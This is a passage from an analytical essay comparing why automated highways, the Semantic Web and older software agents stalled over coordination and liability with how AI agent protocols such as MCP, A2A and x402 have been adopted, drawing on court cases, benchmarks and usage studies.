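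Britain has addressed liability by law. Under a 2018 act, if an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how the car drives. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must still have insurance and take over when the car issues a valid request. In 2025 the government aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so the courts have yet to test it.

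The British system decides who pays the victim and leaves the insurer, the maker and anyone else involved to settle their shares afterwards. This does not make liability small, but it could help if a crash involved faulty data from a roadside unit, because the victim would not have to prove whether the car or the road was responsible.

The United States has no equivalent national law, and cases go through the ordinary courts or end in settlements. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and the company settled with her family within weeks. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but did charge the employee who was supposed to be watching the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

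Most American verdicts concern driver assistance, where a person must still watch the road. Tesla won two California trials over its Autopilot system in 2023, and in April 2024 it settled a case over a fatal 2018 crash just before trial. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver had bent down to look for a dropped phone, and his Tesla killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury set compensation at $129 million and assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver, leaving Tesla's share at about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

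In the Miami verdict, the driver's share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. A carmaker would not have that defence if the car had no driver. Even with that reduction, the total was $243 million, more than two and a half times what the government and the consortium had committed to automated highways by 1997. Tesla nevertheless extended its driverless taxi service to more cities over the following year.

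Losing its permits and regulators' trust after its crash in San Francisco did Cruise far more harm than its settlement with the injured pedestrian. News organisations put the settlement at $8 million to $12 million, about a thousandth of what General Motors spent on the company. California had suspended Cruise's permits partly because regulators believed it had withheld information about the crash.

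### One responsible party or many

These later cases suggest that the division of liability among many parties hindered automated highways more than the total amount of liability did. Suppose one car in a platoon hits the car ahead. The cause might be its own brakes, the other car's radio, a mismatch between two makers' software, a magnet that the highway agency failed to maintain, or a repair that an owner skipped. Each of these would put a different party at fault, so each party has a reason to blame the others.

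Testing could not easily rule out such faults. One workshop participant noted that every change to a car or roadside system would require new checks against all the others. Ten makers with ten model years each would have 100 versions on the road, which gives 10,000 combinations of leading and following car.

Divided liability can also make the same risk cost more. Many states had joint and several liability, under which an injured person can collect the whole award from any one party at fault, which must then recover the others' shares. In the earlier example, 200 in crash costs remained after automation. If four parties each set aside the full 200, their reserves would total 800, and three-quarters of the saving from automation would disappear. A common insurance pool would avoid most of this duplication, but the parties would first have to agree to create one.

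If the amount of liability had been the main obstacle, makers should have preferred to put more of the system in the road. One of the workshop's mixed groups thought vehicle-based systems carried more risk for manufacturers, because highway agencies do not face strict liability and have some immunity. It also expected more liability in mixed traffic than in dedicated lanes. By that reasoning, a self-contained car among human drivers exposes its maker to the most liability, yet that design reached the public. Waymo designs the driving system, runs the service and gives the rider no control, so it can blame few others for most faults.

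Fear of the amount of liability may still have affected what carmakers sold in the meantime. A workshop participant predicted that companies would favour warnings over automatic control, which would delay full automation by decades. For the next 20 years, carmakers did mostly sell systems that left the driver responsible. Unready technology would have had the same effect, so the accurate prediction does not prove that liability was the cause.

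The argument from divided liability also has exceptions. Airlines, aircraft makers and air traffic controllers share responsibility for flights. American railroads installed automatic train braking even though their trains run on one another's tracks. Responsibility is also divided on ordinary roads, but there the driver is usually the one who legally has to pay, and automation removes the driver.

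Other industries obtained legal limits on liability, from Congress for nuclear accidents and from an international convention for air crashes. John Bagby, a professor of business law who spoke at the workshop, argued that such reforms usually follow a crisis, and that suppliers' fear of litigation costs would not count as one. Automated highways had no crashes and no customers, so their supporters had little to persuade Congress with.

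Divided liability was therefore a real obstacle, but law or contracts could have removed it. It also shouldn't be given too much weight, because the radio links stalled even though they left the driver in control and so kept a usual payer in place.

### Who would have run the lanes

The program never settled who would own an automated highway. State agencies were the obvious builders because they already ran the freeways, but many were struggling to pay for maintenance. A private company could have charged tolls that included the cost of liability. But it would have lacked the state's immunity and would have had to convince its bond underwriters that the risk was acceptable. One suggestion at the workshop was to leave the lanes in private hands until states felt able to run them.

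Maintenance would have required skills that highway agencies did not have. Cheon says agencies might have had to change their hiring practices and pay scales to find people who could look after sensors, computers and software. At the workshop, a federal official said his office did not yet see a need to train anyone for automated highways. Car owners would have had to maintain the equipment in their cars, which a workshop paper called a possible weak point.

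An operator would also have had to police the lanes by turning away faulty or unequipped cars, removing breakdowns and guarding against sabotage. The early studies expected the system to test each car as it entered, perhaps while it was moving, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Participants asked whether passing the entrance test would imply that the operator had vouched for the whole car, including that its exhaust was secure and its load properly tied. Ordinary highway agencies make no such check before cars enter a freeway.

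If the split between road owners and car owners was decisive, automated systems should succeed where one body controls both the roads and the vehicles, and fail elsewhere. The successes in mines and ports fit this prediction. So do the failures in Japan and China, where public bodies controlled the roads but could not decide what private buyers or carmakers would do. The closest the United States came to single control was a study of automating Houston's bus and carpool lanes, which the consortium began in April 1996. A transit authority could have equipped its own buses and run them in lanes it already managed, but no American agency opened an automated highway of that kind.

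Driverless taxis do not fit the ownership explanation, because their operators use roads that belong to someone else. Electronic tolling and train braking do not fit it well either, since both spread across many owners. Split ownership is an obstacle only when the road's owner has to do something new. A single owner helps mainly by making negotiation unnecessary, so ownership is hard to separate from coordination.

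### The size and reliability of the funding

The US program had enough money to build and demonstrate cars, but it never had a budget for public lanes. At the average cost in the 1998 review, the $91 million committed by 1997 would have paid for about 32 miles of new highway, excluding land and electronics. With a larger research budget, researchers might have answered more questions about safety and drivers, but that would not have given any state a reason to build the lanes.

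The amount of funding does not appear to have been decisive, since richer programs did not do better. Prometheus had at least eight times as much money and left no shared road system behind. China has spent far more on equipment, and its carmakers are still testing how to use it. The radios in the American proposal also failed to spread, though they would have cost at most $301 per vehicle. Driverless taxis did need billions of dollars, so money can be necessary without being enough.

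Unreliable funding also harmed the program. The 1991 act expired in 1997, but the consortium planned to choose a design in February 2000 and finish testing prototypes in August 2002. The program therefore needed a new Congress to renew its support more than two years before it had a design to show. The Transportation Research Board committee called the cuts "disruptive and financially troublesome", but it also believed that conflicting duties would have hindered the consortium even with full funding.

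Longer support did not produce an automated highway in California or Japan. California kept PATH going before and after the national program, and Japan has returned to road-assisted driving repeatedly since 1989. Patient owners mattered more for self-contained cars. Google and Alphabet paid for 11 years of work before the public service in Phoenix began, while Ford, Volkswagen and General Motors gave up on their ventures.

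Unreliable funding helps explain why the American program ended when it did, but the funding was unreliable partly because officials found the program hard to defend. Few state agencies wanted the lanes, and the benefits were decades away. A guaranteed budget would have kept the engineers at work without changing either fact.

### Waiting for others to act

If coordination was the deciding factor, systems that need many independent adopters should stall unless a law or a single owner brings those adopters in. Systems that are useful enough to a single adopter should spread without that help. These predictions match the record better than those of any of the other explanations.

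The radio links are the most useful test because the main obstacle they still shared with automated highways was that they depended on other people adopting them. The links stalled, while automatic emergency braking and toll tags, which helped their first users, spread without a mandate. Train braking needed a law. Each mine had a single owner, so it didn't depend on other adopters.

The consortium brought together many of the necessary parties, but they agreed only to do research on an automated highway. No member promised to build a lane or sell a car that could use one, so the consortium did not solve the two-sided adoption problem and is not evidence against this explanation.

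Cheon, by contrast, argues that "technology-optimism" was one of the main reasons for the failure, because the program concentrated on engineering and neglected the concerns of states, environmentalists and insurers. The consortium's treatment of liability supports this criticism. But better consultation might only have revealed sooner that the states did not want to go first. They were reluctant because of the cost and politics of lanes that few cars could use, and a more candid report would not have changed either.

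Coordination problems don't fully explain these failures. The radio effort also lost part of its band and had to change technology, although most of the delay came before either event. A system can also fail to attract adopters because it isn't worth its cost. Going first has not yet been enough for China's cities.

### Better sensors and computers

A simpler explanation is that onboard technology improved enough that nobody needed to equip the road. If this was decisive, road-based systems should have prospered while onboard sensors were poor and declined as the sensors improved.

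Competition from onboard systems does not explain the early failures. RCA's cables and loops had no serious onboard alternative in 1957, and Ohio State's cable-guided cars had little competition in 1980, but neither entered public service.

The timing in the 1990s also doesn't fit the claim that onboard technology ended the program. When federal support ended in 1998, the best self-contained cars still needed frequent help from a person, and the first public driverless taxi service was 22 years away. Onboard technology did contribute to the closure in a smaller way, because the department could support driver assistance instead.

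Competition from onboard sensors is a much better explanation for failures after 2000. By 2020, when the FCC took back part of the radio band reserved for vehicle communication, onboard sensors had taken over many of the functions planned for it. In China, most new cars now have driver assistance that relies on their own sensors, while few have radios for direct communication with other vehicles. Waymo's record at intersections also supports this explanation.

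Onboard sensors have not doubled lane capacity, as automated highways were meant to, and Japan still uses roadside sensors where a truck cannot see the traffic it must join. So better onboard technology explains why interest in road-based driving did not recover and why safety stopped being a good argument for it, but it explains less about why nobody built an automated highway to increase capacity.

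### Comparing the five causes

In the table, "fits" means a case turned out as one would expect if the cause were decisive. Liability and funding each have two rows because their parts lead to different results.

| Possible cause | US program | Radio links | Programs abroad | Mines and ports | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of liability | Mixed: makers worried, but officials gave other reasons | Does not fit: drivers kept control | Mixed: a concern, but work continued | Fits: the public stays out | Does not fit: operators bear more and still expand |
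| Divided liability | Fits: nobody had settled who would pay | Does not fit: drivers remained the usual payers | Fits: China lacks clear rules for roadside data | Fits: one operator is responsible | Fits: one company answers for most faults |
| Size of funding | Mixed: enough for research, not for lanes | Does not fit: the radios were cheap | Does not fit: larger budgets, no automated highway | Mixed: costly, but owners gained directly | Fits: operators spent billions |
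| Unreliable funding | Fits: cuts, then closure | Mixed: the radio band was uncertain | Does not fit: Japan kept returning to the idea | Fits: owners absorbed overruns | Fits: patient owners lasted |
| Coordination | Fits: states and drivers each needed the other | Fits: a radio needs other radios | Fits: carmakers are still testing | Fits: one owner equips everything | Fits: nobody else has to invest |
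| Split ownership | Fits: states owned roads, not cars | Fits: many owners, no agreement | Fits: governments controlled roads, not cars | Fits: one owner controls both | Does not fit: operators use other people's roads |
| Better onboard technology | Does not fit: closure came too early | Fits: sensors took over many functions | Mixed: assistance spread, but some sites need roadside data | Mixed: some sites still guide vehicles from the pavement | Fits: the service depends on it |

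Coordination is the only cause in the table without an exception, partly because it is the broadest and includes much of what the others describe. Split ownership creates the need for coordination and also divides liability, because one party maintains the road and another makes the car. Weak support from those parties made the funding harder to defend, and each cut gave them another reason to doubt that the lanes would ever open.

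Onboard technology also acts by making coordination harder. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a self-contained car raised the confidence a driver needed in the lane from 40 to 60 percent. Better sensors only had to give buyers a good enough reason not to wait for a shared road, even if they couldn't match everything it could do.

Companies rarely publish their reasons for projects they never start, so fear of lawsuits could have kept some out of the field without leaving evidence. The record also doesn't show whether a finished highway would have been worth its cost. Agreement among all the parties to go ahead would not have resolved Godbole and Lygeros's doubts about safe gaps between platoons or the planners' doubts about city streets at the exits.

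The record also does not let us fully separate the effects of coordination from those of onboard technology after 2000, because cars kept improving while the radio links stalled. A country could separate them by requiring compatible equipment in every new car and opening lanes for those cars at the same time, but none has done so.

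## Software agents that needed a machine-readable web, 1994 to 2022

In the 1990s, companies and researchers began designing software agents, programs that would book travel, compare prices or arrange appointments across a network with little supervision. Programs of the time could not reliably read text written for people, so the designers asked others to prepare the network for the agents, much as RCA had done with its guide cable.

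### Telescript's travelling agents

General Magic, a Californian company founded in 1990, developed a programming language called Telescript for agents that moved from one computer to another. Jim White, who ran the Telescript work, explained why they moved in *Mobile Agent White Paper* (1996). A program that uses a distant computer normally sends a request for each step and waits for a reply. Deleting 50 old files this way takes 102 messages, because the program has to request a list of the files and then request each deletion, and every request gets a reply. An agent that travels to the computer holding the files can delete them all after one trip across the network. This mattered because the phone and wireless connections of the time were slow.

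White's example of booking a flight works as follows:

1. The traveller enters dates and card details on a handheld device, and a program there creates an agent.
2. The agent runs an instruction called "go". Telescript packs up the agent's code and data, along with the point it has reached in the program, and sends everything to the airline's computer.
3. The agent continues there from its next instruction. It passes the details to a permanent agent belonging to the airline, which compares the visitor's identity with the name on the card and books the seat.
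4. The agent returns to the device with a confirmation number. It leaves a second agent behind to check for delays every hour on the day of the flight.

The airline, like every other business that agents might visit, had to run General Magic's interpreter for the language, called an engine, and provide an agent for visitors to deal with. In Pen-Based Computing's *Speaking With General Magic’s Jim White* (1995), White suggested that owners install the engine on their websites, and thought even half a dozen sites would make agents useful. He also described tools that would let agents fetch pages from sites without the engine. But he admitted that an agent finding "War and Peace" on a page would have "no clue" that it was the name of a book. For the same reason, an agent could not search a hundred shops for a product below a given price. The engine would have let agents visit a site but would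 not have solved this problem.

AT&T, Sony, Motorola and at least a dozen other companies licensed General Magic's technology. In September 1994, AT&T opened PersonaLink, a messaging service for handheld devices. By April 1996 it was the only commercial online service using General Magic's Telescript and had attracted little business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (1996). AT&T closed it that August as part of a move from proprietary networks to the internet (AT&T, 1996). Phone companies in France and the Netherlands had also taken licences. General Magic expected a trial in Japan to support 5,000 users (General Magic, 1996). In the third quarter of 1996, General Magic earned $197,000 from licensing all its products, down from $2.7 million a year earlier.

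Another drawback was that one company, General Magic, owned Telescript. In the *Telescript Language Reference* (1995), it argued that nobody else could write an interpreter for the language without violating its copyright. General Magic offered licences to anyone, but a website owner who used Telescript would still have depended on the company, while an ordinary website needed no licence.

Other developers then built travelling agents in Java, a general-purpose language. *Is Code Still Moving Around?* (Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna, 2007) cites a count of 72 such systems by 2000, but reports "virtually no real-world application" for them. *Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 2004) lists ten reasons for the failure. Two are the lack of an engine on every computer and the lack of a shared vocabulary. The other eight concern performance, security and the difficulty of designing and testing the agents. One security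 problem was that a dishonest host could alter a visiting agent and send it on under its owner's name.

An agent that travelled from site to site could even increase network traffic. Suppose it collects one page of results at each of ten sites and carries them all with it. It moves one page after the first site, two after the second and ten on the way home, which makes 55 page transfers in total. Ten ordinary queries would return ten pages. An agent that kept only the lowest price would avoid this growth, but many tasks require more than a single number.

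Carzaniga and colleagues found that code moving in the other direction, from a website to the user's browser, had succeeded. JavaScript also needs an interpreter on every computer it reaches, but a few browser makers could supply one to almost everybody. Code sent to the browser was easier to build and secure, too. A design could therefore succeed even if it needed software on many machines.

### KQML and FIPA

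Agents that stayed on their own computers needed a way to exchange messages. Researchers funded by DARPA developed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes it as a wrapper around a message. An agent seeking an appointment could send a clinic's agent an "ask-one" message, which requests a single answer. Other fields would name the recipient and the question's language and vocabulary. The question itself, such as "first free time on Tuesday", would be written in a formal language.

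KQML software delivered a question without interpreting it. Two agents using KQML could still fail to communicate if one called a booking an "appointment" and the other a "session". Finin and colleagues wrote that agents also needed a common or translatable language and a shared vocabulary, and they expected many vocabularies to develop.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) tried to standardise more of the system. According to *A World Of Peers*, a memoir by FIPA's founder, 35 people from seven countries attended its first meeting in April 1996, and the group chose four applications to work on, including travel assistance. Its first specifications, approved in October 1997, covered the messages, how to deliver them, and directories for finding agents and their services. In January 1999 four companies connected their agent systems on one local network in Seoul and exchanged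 messages. Like the San Diego demonstration, the test showed that the technology worked among participants who had prepared for it.

FIPA's standards gained users in research and closed systems, partly through JADE, a free software kit, but did not spread on the open web. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) blame the standards' complexity and poor fit with the web. A web server can treat each request separately, while FIPA agents held long conversations using messages formally defined in terms of beliefs and intentions. In an experiment called Agentcities, even agents that followed the standards needed further agreements before they could work together. Labrou, Finin and Peng complained in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* that arguments about the meaning of messages had "monopolized the debate" at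 the expense of practical problems.

### The Semantic Web

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, proposed with two colleagues that publishers should label their pages for machines. Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila (2001), in *The Semantic Web*, illustrate the idea with Lucy, whose mother needs physical therapy:

1. Lucy's agent gets the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent.
2. It looks up clinics within 20 miles that have good ratings and accept her mother's insurance.
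3. It reads labels on a clinic's page stating which days Dr Hartman works and how to request a list of free appointments.
4. It compares those times with the family's calendars and proposes a plan for Lucy to approve.

Each label is a three-part statement, such as "Dr Hartman – works at – this clinic". Each part has its own web address that identifies its meaning, so a program can tell a billing address from a street address. A separate file, called an ontology, defines how terms relate and contains rules for drawing conclusions. It can also record that one site's "zip code" means the same as another's "postal code". Publishers could therefore use different terms, but someone had to write the translations between them.

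The plan deliberately required little intelligence from the agent. Berners-Lee and colleagues wrote that machines would comprehend labelled documents and data, "not human speech and writings". In their example, the clinic's office manager added the labels with off-the-shelf software.

Clinics would gain little from labelling their data until patients had agents, and patients had little reason to use agents until clinics had labelled their data. Lucy's errand also needed several organisations to take part. If 30 percent each of doctors, insurers and clinics had labelled their data, independently of one another, all three would be ready in only 2.7 percent of combinations. At the same adoption rate, both cars in a pair would have radios 9 percent of the time.

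Petrova and colleagues recount that by 2006 Berners-Lee had co-written an article conceding that the idea of a machine-readable web "remains largely unrealised". They blame the failure mainly on incentives, since labelling was expensive and publishers had no way to earn the money back. They also say the reasoning software could not handle the web's errors, gaps and contradictions.

### The labels that publishers did add

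Some machine-readable labels spread once publishers had a reason to add them. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched Schema.org, a common vocabulary for describing things such as products, recipes and events. A publisher can use it to mark a number as a price or a cooking time, and a search engine may then show that information in its results. A listing with a price and a star rating can attract more visitors than a plain link. Publishers have a similar reason to add Facebook's Open Graph labels, which control the title and picture that appear when somebody shares a page.

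Publishers could benefit immediately because millions of people already used the search engines, and no reader needed an agent. The search companies also chose the vocabulary, so publishers didn't have to negotiate one. According to figures cited by Petrova and colleagues, Schema.org labels were on more than 31 percent of web pages by 2016.

The idea that was widely adopted was much smaller. A label giving a recipe's cooking time does not help an agent book a doctor's appointment, and publishers had little reason to label anything that search engines or social networks did not use.

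### Reading pages without labels

Language models learned from large amounts of ordinary text, so they could often work out what a page meant without labels. Berners-Lee and colleagues had used the web page of their co-author James Hendler to show why labels were necessary. To find where he earned his doctorate, a program would have had to guess that the answer was in his biography and then understand the English. By 2022 language models could do this easily. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, following links and quoting from pages in a text-only browser.

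A language model works as a converter, one of the four routes to compatibility that Farrell and Simcoe described. The agent's maker pays for the model, and the publisher does not have to change the page. The model can misread a page or invent a detail, so its output is less exact than a correct label.

Reading web pages also solves only part of Lucy's problem. A model can learn from a clinic's page that Dr Hartman works on Mondays, but not which appointments are free if those are kept in a private database. The clinic needs a way to check that the agent represents a real patient. The 2001 plan relied on access certificates and digital signatures for such checks, and some of today's agent protocols address the same needs.

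### How closely labelled pages resemble equipped roads

The software projects placed the work on different parties, as the types of road equipment did:

| Design | Who had to act | Gain for the first to act | Closest road equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescript | Owners of the sites agents would visit | Little until users had agents | Guide cable |
| KQML and FIPA | Makers of both agents | None without a compatible partner | Car-to-car radio |
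| Semantic Web | Publishers | Little until users had agents | Magnets in the lane |
| Search labels | Publishers | A better listing straight away | Toll tag |

As with the automated highway, the owners of the shared system would have had to invest first, while much of the benefit would have gone to its users. The success of search labels fits this explanation, since publishers added them when they could expect something in return.

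But labelling a web page was much easier than building a highway lane. A publisher could start with a single page, and people could still read it after it was labelled, whereas a dedicated lane takes space from other drivers. If adoption had been the only obstacle, agents should at least have done well on small, fully prepared networks.

Carzaniga and colleagues thought travelling agents could save a great deal of traffic in managing computer networks, where one organisation often controls all the machines. Agents did not catch on even there, partly because companies already had other tools. The researchers also found it hard to program an agent for shopping or information searches to choose its next step without asking the user.

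Expectations had been much higher. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) quotes a 1996 warning that companies ignoring agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". The writer of that warning conceded in 1999 that the assumptions had been too optimistic.

Petrova and colleagues blame publishers' lack of incentive for the fate of the Semantic Web, but elsewhere call the agents' weak reasoning the "primary bottleneck" for the whole field. The two causes probably reinforced each other, because agents that could do little would bring a clinic few patients and so gave it little reason to label its pages. A subsidy for labelling might have produced useful agents by 2010 if incentives were the main problem, but if reasoning was, publishers would have labelled their pages for programs that still could not handle a cancelled appointment or two conflicting addresses.

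PATH's automated cars could follow the magnets and keep their distance once the highway lane was ready, although nobody had tested them in a full traffic system. Software agents, by contrast, needed both better-prepared pages and better reasoning. Language models later improved the reasoning but also reduced the need for labels, so their success does not show whether a fully labelled web would have been enough for the older agents.

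## AI agents that use screens and AI agents that use protocols, 2023 to 2026

Once language models could read ordinary web pages, developers built AI agents that could also act on them. Screen-using agents operate those pages directly, while other agents call a service through an interface built for software, often using an agent protocol. OpenAI tried the second approach in March 2023 with plugins for ChatGPT. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could move a cursor and click. Many products now combine both approaches.

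### Buying a train ticket both ways

A screen-using agent buys a ticket much as a person would:

1. It opens the railway's website and receives a screenshot, or a text outline of the page's buttons and fields.
2. The language model chooses one action, such as typing "York" into the destination field. The agent carries it out and looks at the page again.
3. The agent repeats this for the date, the search button and any pop-ups, then reads the list of trains and picks one.
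4. It signs in to the traveller's account, enters the payment details and checks the confirmation page.

With a protocol, the agent exchanges a few messages with the railway's computer:

1. The agent's application asks the railway's server which tools it offers. The server returns a list, perhaps "search trains" and "buy ticket", with the details each one needs.
2. The model fills in the stations and the date, and the server returns trains and fares as labelled data.
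3. The model picks a train, and the application sends the purchase request, ideally after the traveller approves it.
4. The server charges the traveller and returns a ticket number.

An agent that uses the screen can work on any railway website that lets it in, but it is slow and may misread a page. An agent that uses a protocol can work only if the railway has built a server, and only on the tasks that the server's tools cover. A railway might offer searches and purchases through the server but leave refunds to its website.

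### How the three protocols work

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard for connecting AI agents to services through a protocol instead of a screen. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explains that every new data source had needed its own custom connection. If 10 applications each need a separate connection to each of 1,000 services, developers must write 10,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs to support it only once, so developers write 1,010 implementations.

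An MCP server is a small program that gives agents access to a service, a database or a folder of files. Applications send it requests in a standard text format. In the original design, the application and the server kept a connection open (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*), which suited a server on the user's own computer. In the July 2026 version, each request contains everything the server needs to answer it, so a busy service can spread requests across many machines. FIPA's agents had fitted the web badly for much the same reason, since they relied on long conversations rather than self-contained requests.

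The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent give a job to another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) describes it as a standard for communication between "autonomous peers". For example, a railway's agent would publish an Agent Card, a file listing its skills, web address and sign-in method. A traveller's agent would read the card and send a request, such as one for the cheapest ticket to York on Tuesday. The railway's agent would work out how to do the job, and could report progress or ask a question before delivering the ticket.

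The payment protocol x402 is named after "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had gone almost unused. When an agent requests data, the server replies with the code and a price the agent can read. The agent pays in a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value, and repeats the request. Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses how a user can limit what an agent may spend.

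Each of the three protocols began at a single company and now belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic transferred MCP in December 2025 to the foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation, which had 305 members by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Google had transferred A2A earlier in 2025. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that introduced x402 in May 2025, transferred it in April 2026. Telescript, by contrast, remained the property of General Magic.

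### Published servers, downloads and actual use

The largest figures for MCP are download counts. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's figure for November 2026, which was nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. It covers downloads of the kits that developers use to build MCP software. Automated systems often download the same kit again whenever they rebuild a program, so there are far fewer users than downloads.

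Many published servers do not work. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) counted 24,135 servers in the official registry in August 2026 and tried to start a random 400 of one common type, which runs on the user's own computer. Of the 400, 195 (49 percent) started, 150 failed to start, 53 needed login details and 2 were unavailable. Afsar tried each server once and repaired nothing, so the share that could work is probably higher. The sample excludes servers that companies run online, which made up about half the registry.

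There is less evidence of actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August 2026 reached 98 times their January level, but it gives no January figure, so the total is unknown. It also reports that Resend, an email service, passed a million calls in a month, or about 23 a minute, which is real use but small for an internet service. The foundation promotes MCP and had reason to choose the most impressive cases.

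Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 MCP tools for the UK AI Security Institute. Software development accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27 to 65 percent of use, measured by downloads, between November 2024 and February 2026. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, so some of MCP's success comes from agents that use screens.

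There is less evidence of use for the other two protocols, x402 and A2A. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), with data to September 2026, counted 432,913 x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, but found that the economic activity behind such standards was still limited. It also found A2A throughout the code of the blockchain agents it surveyed, which shows that developers are preparing for A2A but not how many jobs agents pass to one another.

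Wide adoption of MCP has not produced common safety practices. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that only 37.2 percent of 1,723 applications made the agent wait for approval before using a tool. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but Afsar found no such labels on 58.8 percent of the tools in the working servers.

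### The two routes on the same tasks

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated online shops and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest suitable games console or completing a purchase. Each shop had ordinary web pages, an MCP server with its own data format, and NLWeb, an extension of MCP that gave all the shops a common format. A fourth kind of agent searched a ready-made index of the shops' pages. The results are averages for GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4:

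| Route | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 57% | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| MCP | 62% | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 64% | $0.10 | 53 seconds |
| Search index | 68% | $0.10 | 50 seconds |

MCP's accuracy gains over clicking were much smaller than its savings in time and money. With GPT-5, MCP did better than clicking at finding specific products (87 percent against 74) and making purchases (93 against 67), but worse at vague requests (47 against 60) and finding the cheapest product (69 against 75). The older GPT-4.1 completed every purchase task by clicking but only 73 percent of them through MCP.

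Agents with clean data still made bad choices. In the runs with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, the MCP agents chose 330 wrong products and missed 99 right ones, while the search-index agents chose 96 wrong products and missed 147 right ones. Searching the index required no new work from the shops, although the researchers gave those agents special functions for making purchases.

*The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Adding interfaces written by human developers raised the model's success rate from 36.5 to 49.9 percent. But in another setup, which also showed it screenshots, GPT-5 reached 52.9 percent by clicking alone. The quality of a screen-using agent can therefore matter as much as access to a software interface. The interfaces also required more text and more steps, because the agent had to choose among an average of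 437 tools per site.

Four other studies tested agents on computers and phones. *MCPWorld* (2025) compared screen use with MCP in desktop software. *OpenComputer* (2026), *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) and *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compared screen use with a command line, where the agent types commands instead of clicking.

| Study | Tasks | Screen | Software interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MCPWorld* | Everyday desktop tasks | 70.7% | 53.2% (MCP) |
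| *OpenComputer* | 343 desktop tasks | 75.2% (GPT-5.4) | 67.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| *GUI vs. CLI* | 440 desktop tasks | 59.1% (GPT-5.4) | 48.2% (Codex with GPT-5.5) |
| *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* | 45 phone tasks suited to commands | Lower for every agent | 68.9% (Claude Code with Opus 4.7) |

The three command-line studies used different models for the two routes, so they do not isolate the effect of the interface. The phone study favoured commands because its researchers picked tasks that suited commands and ran the screen-using agents on much smaller models. *GUI vs. CLI* is more useful. Its best command-line agent completed between 9.8 and 100 percent of tasks depending on the kind of work, while its best screen-using agent completed between 42.9 and 88.2 percent. A software interface works very well, but only where someone has built the right commands.

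Agents that can use both the screen and a programmatic interface tend to do best. In *MCPWorld*, agents with both completed 75.1 percent of tasks. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), adding a command line let the researchers' own model complete 41 more of 244 desktop tasks. Stronger models still use the screen. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), where agents had both options, GPT-6 Astra scored highest of four models, and 73 percent of its actions involved viewing or operating the screen.

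These results show that agents are in a better position than the cars in the automated highway programs were. A car built for a magnetic lane was of little use without the lane, but an agent without a protocol can usually still do the job, more slowly and at higher cost.

### Why MCP spread

One possible explanation is that MCP servers take little work to build. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) cites a finding that 89 percent of 116 official MCP servers relied at least partly on a software interface the company already had. AI tools also made servers easier to write. According to Stein, they helped with 62 percent of new servers in February 2026, up from 6 percent in January 2025. This would also explain why so many servers are dead, since an owner loses little by abandoning one. But it cannot be the whole explanation,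 because FIPA's standards did not become popular on the open web even though free software was available for them.

MCP is also useful to its first adopter. A programmer can write a server for a folder of files and use it the same day, needing only one compatible application. Like a mining company, the programmer controls both sides. The heavy use of MCP in software development fits this explanation. A2A and x402 offer the first adopter less, because an agent needs another agent to delegate to and a seller needs agents that can pay. Both are also about half a year younger than MCP, which may partly explain their slower start.

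A third explanation is that a few large firms made MCP the default, but growth had begun before OpenAI announced its support in late March 2025. In the sample that Chidambaram and colleagues collected from GitHub, developers created 1,163 MCP projects in February 2025 and 1,860 in March. Large firms seem to have mattered more later, when ordinary businesses began to offer servers to other people's agents. Afsar found that the number of servers available only online rose from 7,057 to 12,004 between mid-July and late August 2026, overtaking the number that run only on users' own computers. The owner of an online server can reach users of both ChatGPT and Claude without negotiating with every maker of agents.

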